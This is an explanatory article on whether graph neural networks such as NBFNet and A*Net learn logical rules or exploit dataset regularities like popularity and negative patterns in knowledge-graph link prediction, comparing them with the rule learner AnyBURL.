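# Do graph neural networks learn logical rules or dataset regularities in knowledge-graph link prediction?

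## What is the task, and what would count as learning a rule?

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each of which links two entities by a relation. A fact has the form relation(head entity, tail entity), so cityOf(London, UK) records that London is a city of the United Kingdom. The collection can be drawn as a network, with entities as points and facts as labelled arrows. Freebase, DBpedia and YAGO are large public examples with general knowledge about people, places and films; others cover a single field such as biomedicine. Almost all of them are incomplete, because checking every possible fact is impractical. Link prediction, often called knowledge graph completion, is the task of working out missing facts from the ones already present, without consulting outside text.

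Some link-prediction systems mine if-then rules from the graph and apply them, so a person can read the rule behind any prediction. Others are graph neural networks, which compute a numerical representation of each entity from those of its neighbours. Betz, Stelzner and colleagues (2024), in *A\*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs*, compared two of the strongest such networks with a good rule-based system and found the networks about five percentage points ahead on the two most common benchmarks. These benchmarks measure only whether the right answer ranks near the top of a list, so they cannot confirm the obvious explanation, that the networks have learned better rules.

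### Facts, queries and rankings

Betz (2025), in *Symbolic Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, explains the task with a small graph of people, places and languages. A simplified version has six facts:

- lives(Lisa, London)
- speaks(Lisa, English)
- lives(Bernd, London)
- cityOf(London, UK)
- hasLanguage(UK, English)
- contains(Europe, UK)

A reader would guess that Bernd speaks English too, although no fact in the list records it. To find out whether a system makes the same guess, researchers split their facts into three parts. The system learns from the training graph. Its developers use the validation set to choose settings and keep the test set back until the end. Suppose the six facts above are the training graph and speaks(Bernd, English) is in the test set. That test fact yields two queries. The answer to the tail query, speaks(Bernd, ?), is English, and the answer to the head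 query, speaks(?, English), is Bernd. For each query, the system scores every entity and sorts them by score. The right answer's position in this order is its rank.

Before ranking the answer under test, researchers usually remove every other correct answer recorded in the training, validation or test set. They call the result the filtered ranking. Suppose the system's list for speaks(Bernd, ?) begins German, French, Italian, English, the answer under test is English, and the validation set contains speaks(Bernd, German). German is also correct, so it would be unfair to mark the system down for placing it above English. Removing German moves English from fourth place to third. But if Bernd also speaks French and no part of the data includes that fact, French stays in the list, and the system is still marked down for placing it above English.

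The standard summary of many ranks is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 divided by each rank. If the right answers to three queries rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.45. A perfect system would get 1. Hits@k is the share of queries with the right answer in the first k places. For the same three ranks, Hits@1 is one third and Hits@10 is 1.

The MRR depends mostly on the top of the list. Moving an answer from second place to first adds 0.5 to that query's reciprocal rank, while moving it from place 100 to 99 adds about 0.0001. The choice of measure can therefore decide which system scores best. Moon, Kang and Ko (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, give an example in which one model ranks the right answers at 1, 2 and 50 and another ranks them at 2, 2 and 5. The first has the better MRR, 0.51 against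 0.40, but the second has the better Hits@5, because it places all three answers in the top five and the first places only two there. When many candidates share a score, giving the right answer the best place among them inflates the result, and Moon and colleagues describe a protocol that assigns the average place instead.

Researchers test link prediction by having the system rank candidate answers rather than label statements true or false. A knowledge graph contains only true statements, so a tester who wanted labels would have to invent the false ones, and random inventions tend to be implausible. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, in *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, give the example of speaks(Obama, Europe), which hardly any model would mistake for true. Ranking avoids this problem, but a rank only compares scores. The right answer can rise because its own score goes up or because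 its rivals' scores go down, and the MRR is the same in both cases.

Most of the evidence on whether graph neural networks learn rules comes from two benchmarks. FB15k-237 is a subset of Freebase with about 14,500 entities, 237 relations and 20,466 test facts. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of English words and the semantic links between them. It has about 41,000 entities but only 11 relations and 3,134 test facts. Both are harder versions of older benchmarks in which many test facts were training facts stated in reverse.

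### Rules, confidence and facts that are missing

In this field, a rule is an if-then statement over relations. Betz, Stelzner and colleagues give the example that bornIn(X, A) and cityOf(A, Y) imply citizenOf(X, Y), where X, A and Y are variables that can stand for any entities. Some rules also name particular entities, such as lives(X, London) implies speaks(X, English).

Rules mined from data usually have exceptions, so each has a confidence, the share of its predictions that appear in the graph it was learned from. In the six-fact graph, the London rule predicts that Lisa speaks English and that Bernd does. The graph contains only the first fact, so the rule's confidence is 1/2, even though the second prediction is also true and is in the test set.

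How we interpret the example depends on what we take a missing fact to mean. Under a closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the graph is false. Under an open-world assumption, its truth is undecided, which is more sensible for a graph known to be incomplete. The standard confidence measure still counts every prediction missing from the graph as a mistake, so a low value may reflect a bad rule or an incomplete graph. Betz also describes a compromise, the partial completeness assumption. If the graph contains one fact of a given relation for an entity, we assume it contains all of them; if it contains none, the missing facts remain undecided. The graph lists no language for Bernd, so the prediction about Bernd is not counted, and the confidence of the London rule rises to 1. A drawback is that the assumption implies Lisa speaks only one language, because the graph lists one for her.

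We can print the rules that an explicit rule system has learned. A network has no such list, so we have to test its behaviour. It is reasonable to say that a network has learned the citizenship rule if giving it a person's birthplace and the country of that city makes it favour the matching citizenship, and if this holds for people and cities in general, not just for a few it met often in training. A stricter standard would require the conclusion every time the conditions hold, while a looser one would require only that its score tends to rise. Researchers disagree about whether networks learn rules partly because they use different standards.

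One reason to test on unfamiliar entities is that a rule should be general. In the transductive setting, which the standard versions of FB15k-237 and WN18RR use, every entity in a test query already occurs in the training graph, and the system can read that graph when it answers. In the inductive setting, a model trains on one graph and then answers queries about another, the target graph, whose entities are new (in some versions the relations are new as well). The model can read the facts in the target graph, but a system that relies on a stored vector for each entity has none for the new ones. A rule made only of variables still applies unchanged, and so does a network like NBFNet, the older of the two that Betz, Stelzner and colleagues tested, because it learns representations of relations but not of individual entities. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) reports that NBFNet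 got the best result on every inductive split of two datasets. Memorised facts about particular entities can't explain that result. But it doesn't show that NBFNet learned rules, since a general preference for well-connected candidates would carry over to a new graph just as easily.

### Four ways to come first

Suppose a system answers the query capitalOf(?, UK) with London. There are at least four different reasons why London might head the list.

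The first is a positive rule. The system may have learned that a city housing a country's legislature is usually its capital. If the graph records that a parliament sits in London and that this parliament is the legislature of the UK, those facts raise London's score.

London may also rank first by elimination. A city is normally the capital of only one country, which is a true constraint of the domain. If the training graph already has Paris and Rome as capitals of other countries, a system can push both down, and London gains two places without any evidence in its favour. Betz, Stelzner and colleagues call such regularities negative patterns. They found one in WN18RR, where a word never has more than one direct broader term, as "colour" is for "red", so words that already have one are poor candidates for another.

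A system that favours frequent answers needs even less information and will often be right. For example, it may predict London simply because London occurs in more facts than any other city in the graph.

The last reason is how the benchmark's builders filtered the test set. Suppose they removed every test fact whose two entities are already linked in the training graph. Then no correct answer to a test query about the UK is linked to the UK in that graph. Manchester and Leeds are linked to it, through cityOf facts, so a system can safely rank them lower. London comes first because it lacks a link that it would almost certainly have in an unfiltered graph. FB15k-237's builders did apply such a filter.

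*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position and ignore shape, so it did very well on new pictures made in the same way but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. No test drawn from the same source as the training data could have revealed this. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that which solution is the intended one lies "in the eye of the beholder". For link prediction, we can define a shortcut as a dataset regularity that raises the score but is not what the benchmark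 is meant to test, and that may fail outside that dataset.

By that definition the benchmark cut is a shortcut. Nobody removes linked pairs from a real graph before asking what is missing from it, so the regularity exists only in the benchmark. The benchmark is meant to test the positive rule, but Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings?*, count it as a bias when one relation almost always accompanies another, as when the creator of a television programme is nearly always its producer too. A rule miner would list the same pattern as a rule with high confidence. It seems better to call it a rule and to object instead that a benchmark full of such pairs is too easy. On YAGO3-10, another common benchmark, about half of the test predictions are of this kind.

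Whether finding the answer by elimination counts as learning a rule is disputed, because elimination meets one half of the definition and arguably fails the other. The constraint is real and will hold for new words and new cities, so elimination can work outside the benchmark, and a person solving the same puzzle would use it too. But a system that relies on it may have no evidence for the answer it ranks first. This does no harm in a test, where the right answer is always among the candidates, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether a proposed fact is true. A system may also mistake a gap in the data for a constraint. If a graph happens to list one language per person, elimination will work on its test set but will wrongly rule out a second language for every bilingual speaker. Whether elimination is knowledge or a shortcut therefore depends on the relation.

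Popularity is the hardest to classify, and models can certainly exploit it. In FB15k-237, the US dollar is the answer to 1,164 of the 1,210 training facts about the currency of a film's budget, and to 146 of the 151 test facts. Rossi and colleagues found that the models always ranked the dollar first when it was the right answer and never got another currency right. Rossi and Matinata, in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, observed that fewer than 15% of the entities in such datasets cover more than 80% of the facts. They asked whether the benchmarks measure how well models learn relations at all, since a model that had learned to predict only US citizens could match one that had tried to learn nationality in detail. The test set does not correct for this, because popularity has a very similar distribution in the training and test sets, according to *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (2025).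 For networks in general, Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* that a method using only the number of links at each node can be nearly optimal. Their task was to tell real links from random unconnected pairs, which is easier than ranking every entity in a graph, so the result does not carry over directly.

Rule-based systems can also use popular answers. Rossi and colleagues removed from the FB15k-237 test set the roughly one-tenth of predictions that a dominant or default answer made easy. The MRR of AnyBURL, the rule miner that serves as the main rule-based baseline in this field, fell from 0.353 to 0.290, and that of ComplEx, a model that learns a vector for each entity, fell from 0.367 to 0.306. These figures imply that both systems had an MRR above 0.9 on the removed predictions. Removing easy predictions lowers any system's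 score, and the drop alone cannot show how either system reached its answers. But it does make it hard to treat reliance on popularity as a problem specific to neural networks. AnyBURL can even express popularity as a rule with a conclusion and no conditions, such as "X lives in Germany".

Whether relying on dataset regularities is a fault depends on what the predictions are for. If new films come from the same place as the earlier ones, the dollar is an excellent guess for their currency. In drug discovery, as Moon and colleagues point out, users care about rare diseases and little-studied genes, and gain little from confirming what is already well known. In their comparison, RotatE, another model based on learned vectors, beat the rule learner RNNLogic in most popularity groups, but RNNLogic had the higher overall MRR, so an overall score can hide large differences between groups. Popularity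 in a benchmark may also differ from popularity in the world. Datasets taken from Freebase contain a disproportionate number of Americans because of how people selected the facts, and a model that has learned this imbalance will do worse on a graph with a different mix.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that neural networks "learn rules" can mean different things. One is that a network can represent a rule, meaning that some setting of its weights makes it behave as, for example, the citizenship rule requires. A mathematical argument about the network's design can show whether such a setting exists, without any training or data.

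A network that is capable of learning a rule may not have learned it. The network that sorted stars from moons by their corners may well have been able to sort them by shape, but training found an easier method. Finding out what a network uses requires examining its internals or changing its input, for instance by adding or deleting a single fact and measuring how the scores change.

An MRR measures how near the top a model ranks the right answers, but it doesn't separate the four reasons they might rank there. If a network scores five points higher than a rule-based system, its mixture of the four worked better on that test set. The gap could come from better positive rules, but it could equally come from a regularity that the rule system cannot express. For example, the rules that AnyBURL mines contain no "not", so it cannot state that a city which is already the capital of one country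 is not the capital of another. A network that can use that constraint will score higher even if both systems have learned the same positive rules.

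## How do a rule learner and a message-passing network score an answer?

Suppose a training graph contains these six facts about a woman called Ana:

- bornIn(ana, porto)
- cityOf(porto, portugal)
- marriedTo(ana, rui)
- citizenOf(rui, portugal)
- votesIn(ana, lyon)
- cityOf(lyon, france)

The query is citizenOf(ana, ?) and the right answer is Portugal. Two paths lead from Ana to Portugal, one through her birthplace and one through her husband. A third path leads to France through the city where she votes. This path is misleading because EU citizens living in another EU country can vote in its local elections. The rule learner AnyBURL and the graph neural network NBFNet can both follow all three paths, but they turn the paths into scores differently.

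### How AnyBURL finds rules

AnyBURL, developed by Betz, Meilicke, Stuckenschmidt and others, learns its rules from the training graph before it answers any query. It samples a path from the graph, writes it as a rule about particular entities, generalises that rule by replacing entities with variables, and estimates the new rule's confidence. It stores the rules that pass a threshold and repeats the process. The user can stop it at any time and keep the rules found so far.

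Suppose the same graph records that Eva was born in Rome, that Rome is a city of Italy, and that Eva is a citizen of Italy. To learn about citizenship, AnyBURL can start from the last of these facts and walk at random through neighbouring ones, in either direction. If it goes from Eva to Rome and from Rome to Italy, the walk and the starting fact form a closed loop. AnyBURL writes this as

citizenOf(eva, italy) ← bornIn(eva, rome), cityOf(rome, italy)

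where the arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". This rule predicts nothing new, since its conclusion is already in the graph. With variables in place of Eva, Rome and Italy, it becomes a rule that applies to anyone:

citizenOf(X, Y) ← bornIn(X, A), cityOf(A, Y)

Few random walks end where they began, so at the last step AnyBURL checks for a fact that would close the loop and follows it if one exists.

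A walk that stops in Rome still yields rules. Replacing only Eva with a variable gives citizenOf(X, italy) ← bornIn(X, rome), a rule that names particular entities. Replacing Rome as well gives citizenOf(X, italy) ← bornIn(X, A), which predicts Italian citizenship for everyone with a recorded birthplace. This is a bad rule, but its confidence measures how bad it is. A rule with no conditions proposes Italy for every tail query about citizenship, with a confidence that reflects how common Italian citizenship is in the graph. AnyBURL does not apply this rule to head queries, where it would propose every entity.

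Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt give two reasons for keeping specific rules, such as the one about Rome, alongside general ones, such as the birthplace rule. The graph may lack the fact that Rome is in Italy, and then only the specific rule can fire. The two rules may also have different confidences, because people born in Rome may be more or less likely than people born in other cities to be citizens of the country of their birth. By default, closed loops yield rules with up to three conditions, and open paths yield rules with one.

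Calculating a rule's confidence exactly would mean following every chain of facts that satisfies its conditions, so AnyBURL estimates it from a sample. For the birthplace rule, it picks a random person who has a birthplace, follows a bornIn fact to a city and a cityOf fact to a country, and checks whether the graph lists the person as a citizen of that country. It stops after 1,000 different pairs of person and country, or earlier if it keeps drawing pairs it already has. An older version of the program searched more systematically, but its samples could all run through one well-connected entity such as the USA, in which case it estimated the confidence of a rule about the USA instead of the general rule.

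This process yields about 5.1 million rules for FB15k-237 and 97,000 for WN18RR, but a small fraction of them accounts for most of the accuracy. In *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026) ran AnyBURL for an hour and then discarded nearly all the rules it had found. On WN18RR, the full set had an MRR of 0.496, calculated from the top 100 answers, and the 64 rules with the most correct predictions had 0.418. Selecting rules by confidence worked much worse, since a rule can be almost always right but apply to only a few queries. On FB15k-237, the full set had an MRR of 0.332, the 1% of rules with the most correct predictions had 0.295, and the 1% with the highest confidence had 0.106.

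AnyBURL's rules contain no negation in their conditions or conclusions, so a rule applied to a query either proposes a candidate or does nothing. Adding a fact to the graph can therefore create new proposals but can't remove existing ones.

### How AnyBURL combines rules that agree

Suppose the birthplace rule has a confidence of 0.8, the corresponding rule about spouses 0.5, and the rule about voting 0.85. The first two propose Portugal and the third proposes France. AnyBURL applies each rule once to the facts in the graph and does not feed the conclusions of one rule into another, so these three proposals are all it has to work with. (Rules without conditions would add a little for every common nationality; they are left out here.)

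The simplest way to score an answer is to take the highest confidence among the rules that propose it. France then ranks above Portugal, by 0.85 to 0.8, and the spouse rule makes no difference. This method produces many ties because one strong rule may propose dozens of candidates. A refinement breaks ties by comparing each candidate's second most confident rule, then the third, and so on. France would still rank above Portugal because their highest confidences differ.

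Noisy-or, the usual alternative, counts every rule. If the rules that propose an answer have confidences c₁ to cₖ, its score is

1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − cₖ)

This gives Portugal a score of 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9, which is higher than France's 0.85. The formula assumes that the rules are right or wrong independently and that the answer is wrong only if they all fail.

Real rules are rarely independent. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt give the example of two rules that predict that a person speaks English, one because the person lives in London (confidence 0.82) and the other because the person lives in the UK (0.81). Noisy-or combines these confidences into 0.97, although the second rule adds almost no evidence to the first. When hundreds of overlapping rules predict the same answer, its score approaches 1 whether or not it is correct. They also show that noisy-or gives the correct probability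 if the rules are independent, while the maximum does so if the rules are as strongly correlated as their confidences allow. Most rule sets lie somewhere between these extremes, and one compromise is to apply noisy-or to only the five most confident rules.

A third method learns from the training graph how much each rule should count. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each rule that proposes the answer and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

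score = σ(b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here b is a constant that may differ between relations. To fit the weights, the system turns every training fact into queries, collects the answers that the rules produce, and labels each answer 1 if the graph contains it and 0 otherwise. Suppose this gives b = −2 and weights of 2.5 for the birthplace rule, 0.5 for the spouse rule and 2.2 for the voting rule. The spouse rule might get such a small weight because most couples come from the same country, so it rarely adds information when the birthplace rule already applies. The three methods then score the two countries as follows.

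| Method | Portugal | France | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.85 | France |
| Noisy-or | 0.90 | 0.85 | Portugal |
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.55 | Portugal |

The rules and the graph are the same in all three rows, so two systems can learn the same rules and still rank answers differently.

Logistic regression also allows negative weights, unless its designers exclude them, so a rule can lower the score of the answer it proposes. This is still far weaker than negation, because AnyBURL discards rules that are hardly ever right, and those are the rules that would identify impossible answers.

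### How NBFNet passes messages

NBFNet, short for Neural Bellman-Ford Network, also works with paths but never writes down a rule. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, designed it to compute one representation for each pair of query entity and candidate, from all the paths between the two. The representation is a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Each fact on a path has a vector of its own. The network combines the vectors along a path with an operation similar to multiplication, written ⊗, and then combines the paths with an operation similar to addition, written ⊕. For Ana and Portugal this gives

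h(ana, portugal) = (bornIn ⊗ cityOf) ⊕ (marriedTo ⊗ citizenOf) ⊕ …

where the dots stand for longer paths.

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them is out of the question. NBFNet uses an idea from the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest routes. Any route to a town must pass through one of the town's neighbours, so we can work out the shortest route to the town from the shortest routes to its neighbours. In the same way, a summary of all paths to Portugal with up to three steps can come from summaries of the paths to its neighbours with up to two. The network proceeds in rounds:

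- **Start.** h₀(v) = q if v is the query entity, and h₀(v) = 0 for every other entity. The vector q is learned and depends on the relation in the query.
- **Message.** In round t, each fact r(x, v) carries the message hₜ₋₁(x) ⊗ w(r, q) from x to v. The vector w(r, q) represents the relation r for the purposes of this query.
- **Aggregation.** hₜ(v) = AGGREGATE(all messages arriving at v, together with h₀(v)).
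- **Score.** After the last round T, the score of v is σ(f(h_T(v))), where f is a small neural network with two layers.

A simplified version of the recursion uses one number per entity, with ordinary multiplication for ⊗ and a sum for the aggregation. Suppose that for queries about citizenship the network has learned a value of 0.8 for bornIn, 0.5 for marriedTo, 0.85 for votesIn, and 1 for both cityOf and citizenOf. Ana starts with the value 1 and every other entity with 0. In the first round, messages from Ana give Porto 0.8, Rui 0.5 and Lyon 0.85. In the second, Portugal receives 0.8 from Porto and 0.5 from Rui, for a total of 1.3, while France receives 0.85 from Lyon, so Portugal ranks first.

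With these simple operations, the network does little more than add up the strengths of rules. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues show that NeuralLP and DRUM, two earlier neural methods for learning weighted rules, are special cases of NBFNet with ordinary multiplication and addition. Like noisy-or, this sum can count related evidence as if it were separate. If Ana had connections to several French cities, their messages could add up and give France a higher score than Portugal, even if all the connections came from a single move abroad.

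The full network is more flexible. It uses vectors of 32 numbers, runs for six rounds, and adds a reversed copy of every fact so that messages can travel in both directions. The vector for a relation depends on the relation in the query, so bornIn can matter a great deal for citizenship and very little for profession. This vector also differs from round to round, which lets the network distinguish a father's mother from a mother's father. The network can aggregate messages with a sum, a mean, a maximum or a learned mixture of these, and then applies a linear transformation and a non-linear function. Because of these last steps, the recursion no longer exactly matches a summary of separate paths, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues concede that they have no guarantee of how much the approximation loses.

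The number of rounds limits the length of the paths the network can use. On FB15k-237, two rounds gave an MRR of 0.345, four gave 0.409, six gave 0.415 and eight gave 0.416. MRR barely improved beyond four rounds, so paths of five or more facts seem to add little. The gain from two rounds to four may come from longer chains of evidence that could be written as rules, but extra rounds also let the network collect more information about the candidate itself, so the cause is unclear.

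That second possibility arises because a message that reaches Portugal can continue to Rui along the reversed citizenOf fact and come back along the original one. Portugal's representation then depends on a fact about its citizens as well as on how Ana is connected to it. Betz, Stelzner and colleagues describe this as a kind of lookup in the training data. This information can also lower a candidate's score, because the vectors may contain negative numbers and the final layers may give any feature a negative weight.

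Zhu, Zhang and colleagues explain individual predictions by measuring how much the score would change if the network gave slightly more weight to a path, then listing the paths with the largest effect. For the nationality of the comedian Oliver Hardy, where the answer was the United States, the top path ran through the impressionist Rich Little, who impersonated Hardy and whose nationality is American. The second ran through Hardy's Scottish American ethnicity and the country where that group lives. Both look like rules, though few people would think of writing the first. But the method lists only the paths that most raise the score of one answer, so it would not show if the United States had come first because the network had lowered the scores of other countries.

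### How A\*Net saves work

In each round, NBFNet sends a message along every fact in the graph and every reversed copy, for a total of 544,230 messages on FB15k-237. Most of them are irrelevant to the query. *A\*Net* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) added a priority function that selects the entities worth pursuing. The name comes from the A\* algorithm, which finds a shortest route faster by exploring promising directions first.

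A\*Net gives each entity it has reached a priority between 0 and 1 by comparing the entity's current representation with the relation in the query. It keeps only the entities with the highest priorities, and then only the highest-priority facts around them. In the example, it might keep Porto and Rui after the first round but drop Lyon, so no message from Lyon would reach France. A\*Net also multiplies each message by its sender's priority, which lets it learn priorities while it learns to answer queries. No training data show which intermediate entities are important, so A\*Net uses the same weights for the priority as for the final score, on the grounds that a right answer must lie on at least one useful path.

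Using 10% of entities and 10% of facts in each round, A\*Net sent 14 times fewer messages than NBFNet on FB15k-237 and 43 times fewer on WN18RR. Its MRR was only slightly lower, at 0.411 against 0.415 on FB15k-237 and 0.549 against 0.551 on WN18RR. On a graph of 2.5 million entities, where NBFNet ran out of memory, A\*Net beat the best embedding model while using only 0.2% of the entities and facts in each round.

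Zhu, Yuan and colleagues also tried simpler ways to choose which entities pass messages on, using FB15k-237. Choosing entities at random gave an MRR of 0.378, while choosing those with the most links gave only 0.347. Highly connected entities seem to be poor choices, perhaps because many unrelated paths run through them. The experiment changed only which entities could pass messages on, so it does not show that A\*Net ignores popularity when it ranks the final candidates.

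### Networks that encode first and embedding models

NBFNet computes new vectors for every query, whereas older message-passing networks compute one vector for each entity and reuse it for all queries. R-GCN (relational graph convolutional network) gives each entity a starting vector and updates it in rounds. In each round, it multiplies each neighbour's vector by a matrix that depends on the relation between them, and adds up the results. CompGCN works in a similar way but also learns a vector for each relation, which it combines with the neighbour's vector to form the message. After the last round, a separate scoring function compares the vectors of the query entity and the candidate.

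In the example, R-GCN would separately compute one vector that summarises Ana's surroundings and another that summarises Portugal's. Porto is a neighbour of both, but the scoring function can detect this only if both vectors encode Porto recognisably. NBFNet avoids this problem because a message from Ana reaches Portugal by passing through Porto.

Encoding first is much faster. On the FB15k-237 test set, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that R-GCN took 18 seconds and NBFNet took four minutes. But R-GCN's MRR was only 0.273, and CompGCN's was 0.355. Message passing alone can't explain the lead of the strongest networks, since R-GCN also does worse than ComplEx, which passes no messages and scored 0.348 in the comparison by Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt.

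ComplEx is an embedding model, so it stores a learned vector for every entity and relation, in this case made of complex numbers, and computes scores from these vectors alone. To score citizenOf(ana, portugal), it flips the sign of the imaginary parts in the vector for Portugal, the tail entity. It then multiplies the result entry by entry with the vectors for Ana and citizenOf, adds up the products and keeps the real part. The sign flip allows the score to change when head and tail swap places.

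Training adjusts ComplEx's vectors until true facts score well, and everything the model learns about Ana must fit into her vector. ComplEx doesn't use the graph after training, so deleting marriedTo(ana, rui) then leaves its scores unchanged. AnyBURL and NBFNet both use the graph when they answer, so the deletion can change their scores for Portugal immediately. Researchers can therefore test how changing a fact affects NBFNet's scores without retraining it.

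### Training on false facts

A network trained only on true facts could learn to give every statement a high score, so it also needs false statements, which a knowledge graph doesn't contain. The standard solution is to corrupt a true fact by replacing one of its entities. Changing the tail of citizenOf(eva, italy) might give citizenOf(eva, france), and changing the head might give citizenOf(rui, italy). NBFNet's developers used 32 corrupted facts for each true one on both main benchmarks. Training treats a corrupted fact as false if the training graph doesn't contain it, so it sometimes penalizes the network for predicting something true.

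Training then minimises a loss, a number that is large when the network's scores are wrong. For one true fact with score p and n corrupted facts with scores p₁ to pₙ, the basic form of the loss is

L = −log p − (1/n) × [log(1 − p₁) + … + log(1 − pₙ)]

The first term falls as the score of the true fact rises, and the second falls as the scores of the corrupted facts drop. If all the scores start at 0.5, raising the true fact's score, p, to 0.9 reduces the loss by 0.59 (with natural logarithms), and so does lowering every corrupted fact's score to 0.1. The network can therefore reduce the loss as much by recognising wrong answers as by finding evidence for right ones.

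Corrupted facts can also teach the network what wrong answers have in common. For the query citizenOf(?, italy), suppose Eva is the right answer and Rui is a corrupted one. The graph already lists Rui as a citizen of Portugal. Eva's only citizenship is the fact being scored, which the training program hides during scoring, so only Rui has a visible citizenship. If this contrast recurs in thousands of examples, the network can learn to give lower scores to people who already have a citizenship. It can then rank Eva above Rui without using any connection between Eva and Italy. Betz, Stelzner and colleagues make the general point that corrupted facts put such negative patterns explicitly into the training data.

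AnyBURL learns much less from wrong answers than a message-passing network does. A rule loses confidence when its predictions are missing from the graph, and the logistic regression learns from proposed answers labeled 0. Both mechanisms can reduce the influence of a bad rule, but neither can create a new rule that identifies wrong answers.

### Why the program must hide the answer during training

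During training, a network answers queries about facts that are already in its graph. If citizenOf(eva, italy) stays in the graph when the query is citizenOf(eva, ?), a message can travel from Eva to Italy along the link the network is supposed to predict. The easiest way to reduce the loss is then to learn that a citizenOf link means citizenship, which is true but doesn't help at test time, when the link is missing. NBFNet therefore removes the direct link between two entities when it trains on that pair.

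AnyBURL avoids the same problem by requiring different variables in a rule to stand for different entities. For example, the rule citizenOf(X, Y) ← citizenOf(X, A), citizenOf(B, A), citizenOf(B, Y) predicts that a person also holds a fellow citizen's second nationality. If A and Y could be the same country, citizenOf(eva, italy) would satisfy the first condition and so count as evidence for itself, making the rule look far more reliable than it is. Because A and Y must differ, the rule can predict Eva's Italian citizenship only if she has another citizenship.

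It is easy to forget to remove the target link, the fact under prediction, from the graph during training. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues note in *Pitfalls in Link Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* that the official example code for DGL, a popular software library for graph networks, omitted this step for four years. They measured the effect of leaving target links in the graph during training. The harm was greatest on a sparse graph of Amazon searches and products, where the average node has only 1.4 links. GraphSAGE, a standard message-passing network, had an MRR of 0.044 with the target links left in and 0.659 with them removed. Removing them improved two other networks from 0.171 to 0.697 and from 0.060 to 0.694.

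On denser graphs the effect was small and did not always go the same way. Training programs process facts in batches, and removing all of a batch's target links also removes links that help the network make its other predictions. In 6 of 11 comparisons, the network performed worse this way than when nothing was removed. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues propose SpotTarget, which removes a target link only if at least one of its ends has few links. If a node has only two links, the target is half of them, so leaving it in badly distorts the node's representation. The representation of a node with hundreds of links barely changes. SpotTarget ranked best of the four strategies tried when averaged over the three denser graphs, but it did not score highest in every comparison. On one network of academic collaborations, a graph convolutional network scored 43.0% on Hits@50 with every target link left in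 and 39.6% with SpotTarget. The advantage was clearest for poorly connected nodes. On a citation network, GraphSAGE's MRR for links where one end had a single connection rose from 0.275 to 0.515.

Leaving target links in the graph at test time causes the opposite problem. It inflates the score, because the model is partly reading its answers from the graph. When Zhu, Zhou and colleagues left these links in the collaboration network, GraphSAGE's Hits@50 rose from 48.6% to 83.8%. Hits@50 for SEAL, a network that examines the surroundings of each candidate link, rose from 57.5% to 99.9%. The standard protocol for FB15k-237 and WN18RR prevents this problem because the graph used at test time contains only training facts.

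None of the graphs in this study is a standard knowledge-graph benchmark, so the effect may differ in size on those. If the number of links matters in the same way, WN18RR should be the more sensitive of the two main benchmarks, because its entities have about four links each in the training graph, compared with about 37 in FB15k-237. Researchers also have to choose how many links to hide during training. Eva may have direct links to Italy besides her citizenship, and NBFNet and A\*Net have an optional setting, remove-one-hop, that hides those too.

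## Can these networks represent logical rules, and are the rules they learn sound?

Path-based networks such as NBFNet can represent a large class of logical rules, and training finds such rules when the data contain little else. These two results are the strongest evidence that the networks learn rules, but they do not show what a network learns from an ordinary graph, where many other regularities also lower the loss. The most detailed studies of that question examined R-GCN, the older network that encodes entities first, and found no rule that the usual form of R-GCN follows on every graph.

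### What NBFNet can represent

*Understanding Expressivity of GNN in Rule Learning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identifies the rules that NBFNet and close relatives such as RED-GNN can represent. These networks all mark the query entity with a special starting vector. Here, a network represents a rule if, on every possible graph, its scores separate the candidates that meet the rule's conditions from those that don't. Qiu and colleagues call this "learning" the rule, but they prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

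They proved that the rules in question are exactly those of graded modal logic, a language that describes an entity by what its neighbours are like. Its descriptions start from simple statements, such as "this is the query entity", and combine them with three operations:

- **Not:** a statement is false of the entity.
- **And:** two statements are both true of it.
- **At least N:** the entity has at least N neighbours, through a given relation, of which a statement is true.

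The citizenship rule from the earlier example, citizenOf(X, Y) ← bornIn(X, A), cityOf(A, Y), takes three statements:

- φ₁(v): v is the query entity.
- φ₂(v): for at least one x, φ₁(x) is true and the graph contains bornIn(x, v).
- φ₃(v): for at least one x, φ₂(x) is true and the graph contains cityOf(x, v).

If the query is about Ana, φ₁ is true only of Ana, φ₂ of Porto and φ₃ of Portugal.

To show that a network can compute such statements, Qiu and colleagues built one that stores 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one. It uses a function c that turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. "Not a" is c(1 − a), and "a and b" is c(a + b − 1). For "at least N", the network adds the neighbours' values into a sum s and computes c(s − N + 1). With N = 3, two suitable neighbours give 0 and three give 1. Porto's value for φ₂ becomes 1 after one round of messages, and Portugal's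 value for φ₃ becomes 1 after the next.

Unlike AnyBURL's rules, this language has "not", so a network can represent a rule that excludes cities that are already capitals. The language can also express counts, so a network can represent "at least 500 people are citizens of this country", which is a measure of popularity. Since the language can express both, the theorem gives no reason to expect a network to learn rules rather than other dataset regularities.

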